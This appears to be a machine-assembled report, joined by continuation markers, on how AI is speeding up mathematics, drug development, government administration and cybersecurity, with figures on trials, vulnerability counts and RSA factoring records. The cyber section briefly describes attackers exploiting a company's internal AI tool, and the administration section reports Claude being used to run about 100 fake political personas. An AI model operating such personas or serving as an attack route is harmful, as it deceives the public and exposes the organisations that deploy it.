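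AI also overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption in computer science about how hard the 3-SAT problem is. The problem is to decide whether some choice of yes or no for each variable can satisfy a long list of conditions. With 60 variables there are about 10^18 combinations, and each extra variable doubles the number. According to the hypothesis, the time needed by even the best method grows exponentially with the number of variables. On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof that the hypothesis is false. Many arguments that other problems are hard had relied on it. But a method that is faster only on sufficiently large problems may not help with the ones engineers have.

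These results are among the strongest evidence that AI can make original discoveries, but their effect on technology may be small for some time. Leech and colleagues see no practical use for October's partial result on the zeta function. Mathematicians also have to understand a proof before they can teach it or build on its ideas themselves, and that now takes much longer than producing the proof. OpenAI describes its own manuscripts as "a form of raw research data".

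### Published science as a whole

Outside mathematics, the published record showed little acceleration up to 2025. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examined the records of nearly all papers posted to arXiv over 20 years and the full text of about 70,000. The number of papers in the AI category had more than quadrupled in recent years, but output in most other fields had sped up only slightly or not at all.

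Papers did not contain more figures, tables or theorems than before. Established authors put their names on more papers, but mainly because teams had grown. When Brand divided the credit for each joint paper among its authors, the established authors' output was nearly flat.

Brand also had AI agents check 4,800 published proofs. Errors that AI can detect had become slightly more common in 2025, and some were simple algebra mistakes. Such errors should have become rarer if researchers were routinely using AI to check their work before posting it. Apparently, many were not, although the tools were already available.

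This study ended before most of the relevant events. The number of combinatorics papers doubled in the first seven months of 2026, and agents can now produce proofs and analyses that they could not in 2025. Paper counts may now overstate AI's contribution to science rather than understate it, because AI makes papers easier to write whether or not they contain anything new. The study is still useful as a baseline and shows how long scientists can take to adopt a tool that would improve their work.

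### From a drug target to an approved drug

A drug usually begins with a target, often a protein involved in a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on it, improve the molecule, and test it in cells and animals. Trials in people follow. In *How to improve R&D productivity*, Paul and colleagues (2010) used figures from large drug companies to estimate how long each stage takes and how often a project survives it:

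| Stage | Years | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a molecule that acts on the target | 1.0 | 80% |
| Turning it into a promising compound | 1.5 | 75% |
| Improving the compound | 2.0 | 85% |
| Safety tests before human trials | 1.0 | 69% |
| Phase I: safety, usually in a few dozen people | 1.5 | 54% |
| Phase II: first real test of whether it works | 2.5 | 34% |
| Phase III: large trials | 2.5 | 70% |
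| Approval and launch | 1.5 | 91% |
| **Whole process** | **13.5** | **4%** |

The first three stages, which make up discovery, take 4.5 years. If AI made them ten times as fast, they would take about five months, and the whole process would fall from 13.5 years to 9.45, a speed-up of 1.4 times. Even instant discovery would leave nine years of testing and approval, so by Amdahl's law the speed-up could never exceed 1.5 times.

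The table's figures are old, but newer ones lower the maximum speed-up. A study of trials from 2011 to 2020, published by the trade association BIO in 2021, put the average time from the start of Phase I to approval at 10.5 years, compared with eight in the table. Using the newer figure, instant discovery would speed up the whole process by a factor of about 1.4.

To make the process ten times as fast, a company would have to finish everything in 16 months, less than Phase I alone takes in the table. Dario Amodei's hope for medicine in *Machines of Loving Grace* therefore depends on drugs with effects large enough to shorten the trials. If discovery were instant and everything after it took half as long, a drug would reach patients in 4.5 years, three times as fast as now.

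AI could also produce more drugs without producing any single one much sooner. In the table, about 12% of drugs that enter Phase I reach the market. If AI chose targets so well that the Phase II success rate doubled to 68%, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs. Ten times as many good candidates could eventually yield ten times as many drugs, if there were enough hospitals, patients and money to test them all, but patients would still wait about nine years for the first of them.

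The 12% success rate is close to the 9% of problems on which OpenAI's model made progress. A failed attempt in mathematics uses some computing time, but a drug that fails in Phase II has already taken years of work, and nobody can run a thousand more trials overnight. Similar success rates therefore produce far more results in mathematics than in drug development.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

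The early record of AI-designed drugs suggests that AI has helped more with chemistry than with knowing how to treat a disease. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted results up to the end of 2023. Of the 24 such drugs that had completed Phase I, 21 had succeeded, compared with roughly half across the drug industry. In Phase II, four out of ten succeeded, about the usual rate.

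This pattern makes sense. Phase I depends largely on whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, properties that designers can optimise, whereas Phase II depends on whether acting on the chosen target helps patients. However, ten drugs are too few to rule out a substantial improvement, and most came from AI methods older than today's language models.

Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is one of the best-known examples. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and AI helped find both its target and the molecule itself. Insilico went from target to candidate drug in about 18 months, three years less than the 4.5 years in the table. That difference is enough to make the whole process about 1.3 times as fast.

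The Phase II results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial had only 71 patients in four groups, so a larger trial is needed to find out whether the benefit is real and lasts.

### AI in the laboratory and the clinic

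Physical experiments can sometimes be fast. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to find cheaper ways of making proteins outside living cells. The model designed mixtures of ingredients, robots tested them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, making the protein cost 40% less than with the best published method.

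People still prepared the materials and oversaw the equipment, and the result covers one protein in one production system. Even so, the experiment looks much like the optimisation of computer code, because it had a clear score, each round was short, and robots could run thousands of tests at once. Laboratory work of this kind may speed up a great deal, but a study of ageing in mice is still limited by how quickly the mice age.

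AI could help patients sooner in diagnosis, which can improve without a new drug. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" discuss a case. The system starts with limited information and must ask questions and order tests before it names a disease. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials (Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence*, 2026). On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

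Park (2026) reports on the Korean news site iNews24 that the hard set contained 304 cases, and that physicians without reference materials solved only 22% of them. But these physicians were generalists, and hospitals usually give such cases to specialists or to a team. The fairest test of MAI-DxO would compare it with such a team, and then measure how well the team does when it uses MAI-DxO.

The cases were also simulated. In a real clinic, patients forget symptoms, tests go wrong and some complaints have no serious cause. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish whether patients would do better. A hospital study with real patients is planned in Boston. If it succeeds, hospitals could begin to benefit from existing models, though patients whose disease has no treatment would gain much less.

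### What self-improvement would add

All these results came from models that people and AI built together, without a fully automated loop. They show that current models have valuable abilities outside AI research, but not that the improvements AI systems make to their successors will carry over to science equally well. A new training method might produce a far better programmer and only a slightly better biologist.

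Self-improvement could add a lot to mathematics. Cheaper models would allow more attempts at the 91% of problems that OpenAI's model did not solve, and more capable models might solve them on the first try. A correct proof can also be published without a nine-year wait. The remaining limits are how interesting the problems are and how quickly people can understand the answers.

Drug discovery would soon gain much less from speed alone. If one generation of AI made discovery ten times as fast and a later one made it a hundred times as fast, the later one would bring a drug to market less than five months sooner than the first. To help much more, it would have to do something different, such as predict which targets will work in people or design trials that reach an answer sooner. It might also need data about human biology that nobody has collected, a kind of shortage that could keep broad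 capabilities from accelerating.

Self-improvement also affects when such an AI system arrives. If faster AI research delivered an excellent drug designer in 2028 instead of 2030, the first drugs it designed might reach patients in 2037 instead of 2039. Getting them two years earlier would benefit people with a fatal disease. But companies and regulators would have to change how they test drugs to compress decades of medical progress into one decade.

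### Data that would show a general speed-up

The best evidence would be a change of pace in many fields that have little in common with AI research. METR points to a database of the costs of 66 technologies that ends in 2013. Researchers could extend it to the present and check whether costs have begun to fall faster. A faster fall in one industry could have many causes, but one across dozens of unrelated industries soon after AI improved would be hard to explain without AI.

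Medicine needs measures of AI's effect that change sooner than the number of approved drugs. Companies could publish how long they take to get from a target to a human trial, and how AI-designed drugs do in Phase II compared with other drugs for the same diseases. A shorter discovery time would show up first. A higher Phase II success rate would matter much more, because it would mean AI had helped solve the problem that stops most drugs.

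An experiment could separate AI's contribution from other factors. A funder could give randomly chosen biology laboratories the newest models and the staff to use them, give other laboratories the same amount of money to spend as they liked, and count how many of each group's results other scientists had reproduced after two years. Repeating the experiment with each new generation of models would test whether progress in AI also accelerates biology. If models kept getting better at AI research while the advantage to biologists stayed the same, the acceleration would not be carrying over to biology.

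## Public administration and state power

Public administration is the everyday work of government, such as deciding benefit claims, assessing tax, issuing permits, buying goods and services, and drafting and analysing policy. Much of it is reading documents, comparing them with rules and recording a decision. AI can do this work without waiting for a laboratory or a clinical trial, so administration might speed up sooner than medicine. But a government that can read and act on millions of records can also watch its citizens more closely.

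### Few people doing the work of many

The claim that 100 people could do the work of 1,000, or eventually of 100,000, depends on delegation. Anthropic expects each employee to sit on top of "a pyramid of agents", assigning work and judging the results.

A government office can handle ten times as many cases with the same staff only if each case takes a tenth of the staff time. Suppose an official spends an hour on a benefit claim, including 45 minutes reading, checking and writing and 15 minutes talking to the claimant. If AI does the paperwork and the official spends five minutes reviewing it, the claim takes 20 minutes, so the office can handle three times as many. To handle ten times as many, the official would have to fit the review and the conversation into six minutes. The office could review only a sample of claims or have a chatbot talk to claimants, but either change would remove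 some of the human judgement that protects people from mistakes.

### Time savings in government trials

Government trials have measured much smaller gains. In late 2024, the UK government gave 20,000 staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. After three months, they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The government publicised the result as part of its push to save £45 billion, although the trial had no comparison group.

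The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared survey responses from 1,716 staff who had Copilot and 2,535 who did not, adjusting for differences in their jobs, grades and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day, about 4% of working time. Staff had volunteered for Copilot or colleagues had nominated them, so the adjustment may not have removed all the bias. The estimate also relied on what staff said about their own work, and the trial left out the frontline staff who deal with claimants.

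The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) examined individual tasks. The department gave out 1,000 licences and asked the holders to keep a diary for a week, which 32% did. They recorded how long each task took and guessed how long it would have taken without Copilot. If someone didn't use Copilot's output, or did a task only because they had Copilot, the evaluators counted the time spent as a loss:

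| Task | Average hours saved, as reported | After the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

The evaluators also timed 11 people at work. Copilot users summarised reports in under 13 minutes, while the others took almost 42. But the Copilot users were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel, where the diaries had shown a time saving. Eleven people are too few to give reliable figures, but the mismatch between the diaries and the timings is another reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

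The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made anyone more productive, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed an improvement. Some users spent the time on policy work, while others went to training sessions or took a lunchtime walk. Productivity was not a key aim of the study, so the department collected little data on it and could have missed a gain. By July 2026, the department was facing criticism over an "AI-enabled" restructure. Civil Service World's *Technology cannot replace trust* (2026) argued that staff must be involved in reform rather than have it imposed on them.

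Japanese officials report savings of a similar size. AiSeek's *71.7% of Gen-nai respondents satisfied* (2026) describes a survey that estimated the government's own AI tool saves 1.83 hours a week, or 22 minutes a day. Nearly a third of respondents rarely or never used the tool.

Reported savings are larger for some kinds of work. British government programmers reported saving 56 minutes a day with AI coding assistants, according to Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*, though optimism might have inflated the figure, according to the trial's own report. Pennsylvania trained 175 employees to use ChatGPT and reported that they saved an average of 95 minutes when using it to draft and summarise long documents (McCue (2026), in *NJSPL Co-Principal Investigator Gregory Porumbescu Co-Authors Report on Government Officials' AI Use*).

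Productivity gains by individual employees don't automatically change how an office works. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy et al., 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public employees in ten countries. Of those who used AI, 79% said it made them more productive, but only 29% said that more was now expected of them. In the EU countries, 65% used generative AI, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI, a step that normally comes before building procedures around it. The respondents came from an online recruitment site, so they may have been keener on technology than most officials.

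These trials tested tools from 2024 and early 2025, before AI agents could do a day's work on their own, so they reveal little about what an office could achieve with the agents of late 2026. Evaluations are also published too slowly to keep up with the technology. The Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), an evaluation of an AI tool the department had built itself, came out 18 months after the trial ended, by which time the government had replaced the department.

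### What a better model adds

A randomised experiment gives a better idea of what would happen if AI improved and the people using it did not. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about American food benefits. The caseworkers worked for nonprofits that help people apply. A control group of 31 answered without help and got 49% right. The rest saw a chatbot's suggestion next to each question, and the experimenters decided in advance how many of the suggestions would be correct:

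| Correct suggestions | Caseworkers' average score |
|---|---|
| None shown | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Caseworkers' accuracy was only three percentage points higher with nearly perfect advice than with good advice. On the hardest questions, those who received only correct suggestions still scored 65%, because they rejected many of them. They also accepted wrong suggestions, which reduced their accuracy on easy questions by two-thirds.

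If this pattern holds in real offices, agencies would lose much of the benefit of a better model as long as a person makes the final choice. An agency could avoid this loss by letting the AI decide alone, but then nobody would catch its remaining mistakes. Caseworkers might learn to trust a reliable chatbot over several months, which a single test cannot show. But use tended to decline during a 14-week pilot of a real chatbot in Los Angeles (Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*).

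Even small time savings can make a large difference to people who are waiting. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) applies queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to food benefits, and its model can treat AI as a way to shorten the time each applicant needs. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from joining a queue to being finished is:

time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If an office can handle 100 calls an hour and receives 95, callers spend an average of 12 minutes waiting and talking. If AI raises capacity by 5%, to 105 calls an hour, the average falls to six minutes. But if AI also makes it easier to apply or complain, and calls rise to 100 an hour, the average goes back up to 12 minutes.

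### Why productivity statistics don't settle the question

Official statistics are too coarse to reveal gains as small as those in the trials. Esnaashari and colleagues cite figures showing that productivity in British public services grew by only 0.2% a year from 1997 to 2019, despite two decades of digital projects. It grew by 1.4% in 2023, but was still about 4% below its pre-pandemic level.

If a quarter of public employees each saved 19 minutes a day and spent it all on useful work, productivity would rise by about 1.1%. Spread over three years, that is less than 0.4% a year, about a third of the difference between 2023 and an average year before the pandemic. Statisticians could not distinguish such a gain from ordinary variation.

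Government output is hard to measure because most of it has no price. For some services, such as defence, statisticians have traditionally assumed that output equals the resources used, so measured productivity stays the same even if the service becomes more efficient.

National productivity also changes with investment, the business cycle and the mix of industries, and companies often adopt AI while changing other things. There is no similar economy without AI to compare with. A good or bad year for productivity in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about AI's effect.

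### Surveillance and influence as office work

Many steps in surveillance are also part of ordinary administration. An office that links tax, housing and employment records can find people who have not claimed a benefit they are entitled to. The same office, given different instructions, can look for people who associate with the government's critics.

Labour used to limit how many of its people's messages a state could read. If an official needs five minutes to read what one person writes in a day, reading the messages of a million people takes about 11,000 full-time staff. Those messages would total roughly two billion tokens a day, which would cost about $80 to process at the price of $0.04 per million tokens that MacAskill and Moorhouse give for a basic model.

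Such a system would make many mistakes, and errors hold back lawful uses of AI more than repressive ones. Suppose the system is right about 99% of people, and officials are looking for 100 people in the million. It would correctly flag 99 of them, along with about 10,000 others. A government that has to investigate each suspect fairly would get little use from that list, while one willing to punish people on suspicion could use it at once.

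AI companies have documented several attempts to use AI for state surveillance. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a surveillance tool. According to the sales material, the tool scanned social media for calls to protest about human rights in China and reported them to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI believed the tool itself ran on Llama, a model from Meta that anyone can download, so banning the accounts would not have stopped it. In October 2025, OpenAI described a user with apparent links to the Chinese government who had asked for help with a proposal to track Uyghurs through their travel and police records.

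Influence operations also involve a lot of administration, because somebody has to manage the fake accounts. In April 2025, Anthropic reported that a commercial operation had used Claude to run about 100 invented political personas on social media. Claude wrote their comments and decided when each persona should comment, like or share, coordination that would otherwise need a team. None of the posts went viral, and the case does not show that anyone changed their mind. Anthropic warns that future operations could tailor manipulation to each individual at a scale no human team could match.

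Officials can also refuse to carry out an unlawful order or tell a journalist about it. This is one reason Chan and colleagues worry about automating the state's work.

### Steps that are slow on purpose

Before a state acts against someone, the law often requires it to give notice, hear the person's side and allow an appeal. Elections let voters remove a government, and using AI can't bring an election forward any sooner than the constitution allows. AI can prepare the paperwork for all these procedures, but people still need time to find evidence, get advice and decide.

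Even without modern language models, automated decisions have harmed people in several countries where these protections did not keep up. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) examines 30 cases about government benefits. In one, Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income, which produced false debts for people whose earnings varied. In another, software in Michigan wrongly accused unemployed people of fraud. In 2020, a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a system that combined personal records to look for welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 after its tax authority falsely accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud.

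When an office makes decisions faster, a faulty rule reaches more people before a court strikes it down. If the office applies the rule to 1,000 people every working day and the court takes six months, about 125,000 people will have received a faulty decision. If AI raises the pace to 10,000 a day, the number is 1.25 million. This is a good reason to delay the effect of an automated decision until the person has had a chance to answer it. It also supports Narayanan's more general view that human bottlenecks can be worth keeping.

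Not every delay protects people, though. In 2017, injured American veterans were waiting an average of five to seven years for a decision on disability benefit appeals, and some died before receiving one. Most of that time did not help veterans prepare their cases. AI could safely reduce the time that papers sit idle before a hearing, as long as citizens keep the time they use to prepare and present their cases.

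### Evidence that governments could collect

The largest gap in the evidence concerns the quality of decisions made with current AI agents. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that controlled experiments often lack realism, while field experiments capture how people behave at work. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) is a simulation study of errors in food benefits, so real staff and claimants might respond differently.

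A welfare agency could randomly choose which offices receive AI agents, then compare how long claimants wait for a correct decision and what each decision costs. Auditors who don't know which offices used AI could re-decide a sample of claims, looking for people who were wrongly refused or paid too much. The agency would also need to count appeals, because an office can look efficient while passing its mistakes on to the courts. Publishing the results within a few months and repeating the trial with newer models would show whether progress in AI was reaching the public.

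The surveillance cases above came to light because somebody used a commercial model and its developer noticed. A developer can't see how a state uses its own copy of a downloadable model, so detecting that use requires other evidence. Democratic governments could at least require their own agencies to log every automated search of personal records, and give an independent inspector the power to read the logs. For other governments, the evidence will probably keep coming from leaks, defectors and occasional careless use of ChatGPT.

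## Cyberattack and cyber defence

Computer security is a clear example of a dual-use skill. Both a program's owner and an attacker have to search it for vulnerabilities, and a model that is good at reading code helps them in the same way with this search. Once they find a flaw, the owner writes a patch to repair it, while the attacker writes an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it.

Both also work at digital speed, which may be why METR's study of discovery rates found its clearest acceleration here.

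### From discovery to installation

After someone finds a flaw in a program, defenders have to confirm that it is real and tell the program's maintainers, who write, test and publish a patch. Every user then has to install it. By convention, finders keep a flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner, so that users have time to update. Attackers only have to turn the flaw into a working exploit and find somebody who hasn't installed the patch. A published patch can help them, because it shows where the flaw was.

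AI can speed up most of the work of both attackers and defenders. It helps least with installing updates, because a hospital has to test an update before putting it on medical equipment, and many people never update their home devices.

AI that helps attackers and defenders equally can still favour the attacker. Suppose a software owner would find a flaw after 20 days of searching, an attacker would find it after 100 days, and repairing the flaw and installing the fix takes 75 days. Without AI, users are safe on day 95, five days before the attacker finds the flaw. If AI makes searching ten times as fast for both but repair and installation still take 75 days, the owner finds the flaw on day 2 and users are safe on day 77. The attacker finds it on day 10, so users are exposed for 67 days. To prevent this, the owner would have to cut repair and installation to eight days or start searching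 67 days before the attacker.

### Project Glasswing

To give defenders a head start, Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026. The project let about 50 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws before the public could use any model of that class. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

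Anthropic says that finding flaws used to be the bottleneck in software security, and that the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and patching them. Its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects shows how large the difference has become. Anyone can read and reuse open-source code, and volunteers often maintain it. These are the figures for flaws of high or critical severity:

| Stage reached by 22 May | Flaws |
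|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had checked them | 1,752 |
| They proved to be real | 1,587 |
| They proved to be real and high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported them to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched them | 75 |

The 530 reports include 175 flaws that only the model had rated, because some maintainers asked to receive reports without further checks.

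The last row makes the situation look worse than it was. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed patches that maintainers released without an announcement. On average, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch. But maintainers were already struggling with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

Companies that owned their code patched vulnerabilities faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities using Claude Opus 4.7, which is less skilled at finding flaws than the best model. The speed of repair seems to depend more on having staff who can change the code than on having the best model.

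In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but thought it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of them. He also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, since publishing them would help attackers. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the total of ten thousand, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in that total because it sells security tools. Mozilla's figure is stronger evidence because Mozilla fixed the flaws itself.

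### How fast cyber capability is growing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures cyber capability with time horizons. AISI requires an 80% success rate, while METR usually requires 50%. Under AISI's test conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. Over a year, the first rate would make the horizon 2.8 times as long and the second 5.9 times. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than the faster trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a still faster trend.

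That question could not be answered because the tests had become too easy. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task so that old and new models can be compared. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them.

The rapid growth is better established. The estimated doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model released before Mythos Preview is left out. METR's data on ordinary software tasks imply a similar doubling time of about 4.2 months, which suggests that skill at attacking computers may largely come from general programming skill. If so, developers who train models to do AI research also make them better at cyberattacks, even if they don't intend to.

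AISI also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. One such attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. However, the models started with access to the network, and nobody was defending it. The results are a reasonable guide to what AI could do to a small, neglected network, but not to how it would fare against a well-defended bank.

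### The RSA records

AI can also weaken a defence without finding a mistake in a program. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, depends on a number made by multiplying two large secret primes. Anyone who can factor this number, that is, recover the two primes, can read the messages. Factoring a large number is extremely slow, but checking an answer takes a single division.

In 1991, RSA Security published a list of such numbers as a challenge. From 2020, the largest that anyone had factored was 829 bits long. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that the record was broken twice in 16 days in September 2026.

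Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored an 862-bit number on 3 September. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, kjfriedo's Slovak summary of Lu's technical account, reports that the calculation took about two weeks and 4,900 GPU-days (days of work by one specialised chip), which would cost about $414,000. Cognition's Devin agents helped adapt an existing open-source program to these chips and tune it. Lu says this made the longest stage about ten times cheaper than with the best public method.

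On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit number (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). The calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*).

Both records came from better engineering, not a new algorithm. Most current RSA keys have at least 2,048 bits. *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks the records, estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit key would be about 35 billion times as hard as factoring the 896-bit number. Even if AI cut the computation needed by another factor of ten, it would still be about 3.5 billion times as hard.

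Old 1,024-bit keys are much more vulnerable. Ivezic reports that Weis thinks many organisations with data centres full of chips could now break one. In November, Google DeepMind's agents and human cryptographers found ways to factor these keys, and to forge the digital signatures that depend on them, with less computation (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

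These results give owners a reason to replace their old keys, but they also show attackers that the keys are worth attacking. A new key protects only future messages. Somebody who copied encrypted files years ago can keep them until breaking the old key becomes practical, so owners of long-lived secrets have to replace their keys years before that happens.

It is hard to say how much AI contributed. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* initially reported that Lu had seemingly used no AI. His technical account later described the agents' work. Cognition sells Devin, so it has a reason to emphasise that work. Nobody has measured how long the same engineering would have taken Lu or Weis without AI.

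### What AI added to the Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

In June, according to Binance, an employee who wanted to install an AI coding tool clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded tampered software. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on its wallet software. In September they used a fake job interview to get malicious code onto another engineer's computer. In October they used that computer to exploit one of Binance's internal AI tools.

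This account comes from *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026). "Vibe coding" means having AI write a program from loose instructions. The headline blames AI too much, because the advertisement could have offered any popular program, and a fake recruiter doesn't need AI. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) puts more emphasis on the interview and mentions the AI tool as one of several steps.

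Landymore speculates that the hackers may have used AI to make the personal photos and videos that won the engineer's trust. The money laundering involved about 40,000 transactions, with a new wallet every 25 seconds. Greig reports that Tom Robinson of the security firm Elliptic thinks this was probably ordinary automation overseen by people, though it might look like the work of an AI agent.

The internal AI tool is the part of the attack most likely to be new, since malicious downloads and fake recruiters are old tricks. But even if the hackers used it at a crucial moment, they might have found another way in without it, perhaps a few days later. To find out, investigators would have to work out what else the hackers could have reached from the engineer's computer, which is difficult because the hackers destroyed many of their traces.

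The same group had already stolen $1.4 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025, when AI agents were much weaker. AI may have made the Binance theft easier or larger, but the public evidence doesn't show by how much. The case does show that a company's own AI tools can give intruders another way to do damage.

### Whether defenders or attackers gain more

Defenders own the code, so they can scan it and remove flaws before release. One patch can protect everybody who installs it. If a program has a limited number of flaws that AI can find, repeated scans should leave fewer and fewer for attackers. Anthropic expects this to make important software much safer in the long run. The number of flaws may not fall quickly, though, if AI also helps companies write far more new code.

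Attackers need only one unpatched system. An organisation that updates 99% of its 1,000 computers still has ten that an attacker can use. Some old devices never get another update because the manufacturer has discontinued them. Scanning code would not have prevented the fake job interview at Binance.

An attacker usually has to do more than get into one computer. In an attack with 32 steps, such as AISI's simulation, an intruder who has a 1% chance of triggering an alarm at each step goes unnoticed 72% of the time. If better monitoring raises that chance to 5%, the figure falls to 19%. Defenders can therefore survive some unpatched flaws if they watch their networks closely and respond quickly.

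The balance between attack and defence will probably differ between organisations. A large software company can scan its own code, pay people to fix it and install updates automatically. A small hospital depends on others for patches and may have nobody to watch its network at night. AI could therefore make the company safer while making the hospital less safe. Over several years the hospital should also benefit from better software, but first it has to get through a period in which attackers find flaws faster than it can install patches.

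### How faster AI progress would change the window

Defenders' head start depends on how long a capability takes to reach downloadable models, which their developers can't monitor or withdraw. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best downloadable models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

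Mythos Preview showed its large jump in cyber capability in April 2026. If the measured gap holds, downloadable models would match it between August and November, although AISI cautioned that they might not make that jump so quickly. Downloadable models are also cheap to run. A long attempt at the simulated company attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, a downloadable model that got about as far.

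Faster AI progress could shorten or lengthen the window. If every developer became ten times as fast, a five-month gap might shrink to about 15 days. In the earlier example, a five-month head start is more than enough to repair the flaw before attackers find it. With a 15-day head start, attackers would find it on day 25, and users would be exposed for 52 days. More intelligent AI would not help much unless it also sped up repair and installation.

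If recursive self-improvement sped up only the leading developer, its rivals could take as long as before to reach any given capability, and so fall further behind. Defenders would have more time and better tools if the leader shared its model with them and nobody stole it. A leader that kept its model secret would leave everyone else's software unrepaired and could attack that software itself.

More frequent model releases could also overwhelm the maintainers who repair software. If each new model uncovers 1,000 serious flaws that its predecessor missed, and maintainers can repair 200 a month, they can keep up with a new model every six months. If a new model arrives every two months, they can repair only 400 flaws in that time, and the backlog grows by 600 with each release. AI could prevent this by writing and testing patches as quickly as it finds flaws, but maintainers would have to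 be willing to accept patches that they had less time to read.

### Statistics that would show who is ahead

The share of flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists would help show whether attackers or defenders are winning. So would comparing the time from a patch's release to the first attack that exploits the flaw with the time until 90% of affected systems have the patch. If attacks start sooner and installation doesn't speed up, attackers are gaining. The remaining 10% of systems need a separate count, since they may include the hospitals and power stations that matter most. The number of flaws discovered can't show who is winning, because it rises when defenders search harder and also when software gets worse.

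Software owners could also scan the same sample of old programs with each new model. If repeated scans and repairs are depleting the flaws, each model should find fewer serious ones than the last, even if it is better at searching. A steady or rising number would suggest that many flaws will remain for attackers to find with the next model.

Losses matter most to victims, but a few huge thefts can distort the totals. Greig reports that the security firm Chainalysis attributes more than $13 billion in cryptocurrency losses from 2021 to 2026 to suspected North Korean hacks. The Binance theft alone would be nearly half of that. Insurers could instead track how many similar companies suffer a serious attack each year and how much each one loses. To identify AI's role, investigators would need to record which steps of an attack involved AI and estimate how long a skilled person would have needed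 for each.

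## Biological and other weapons

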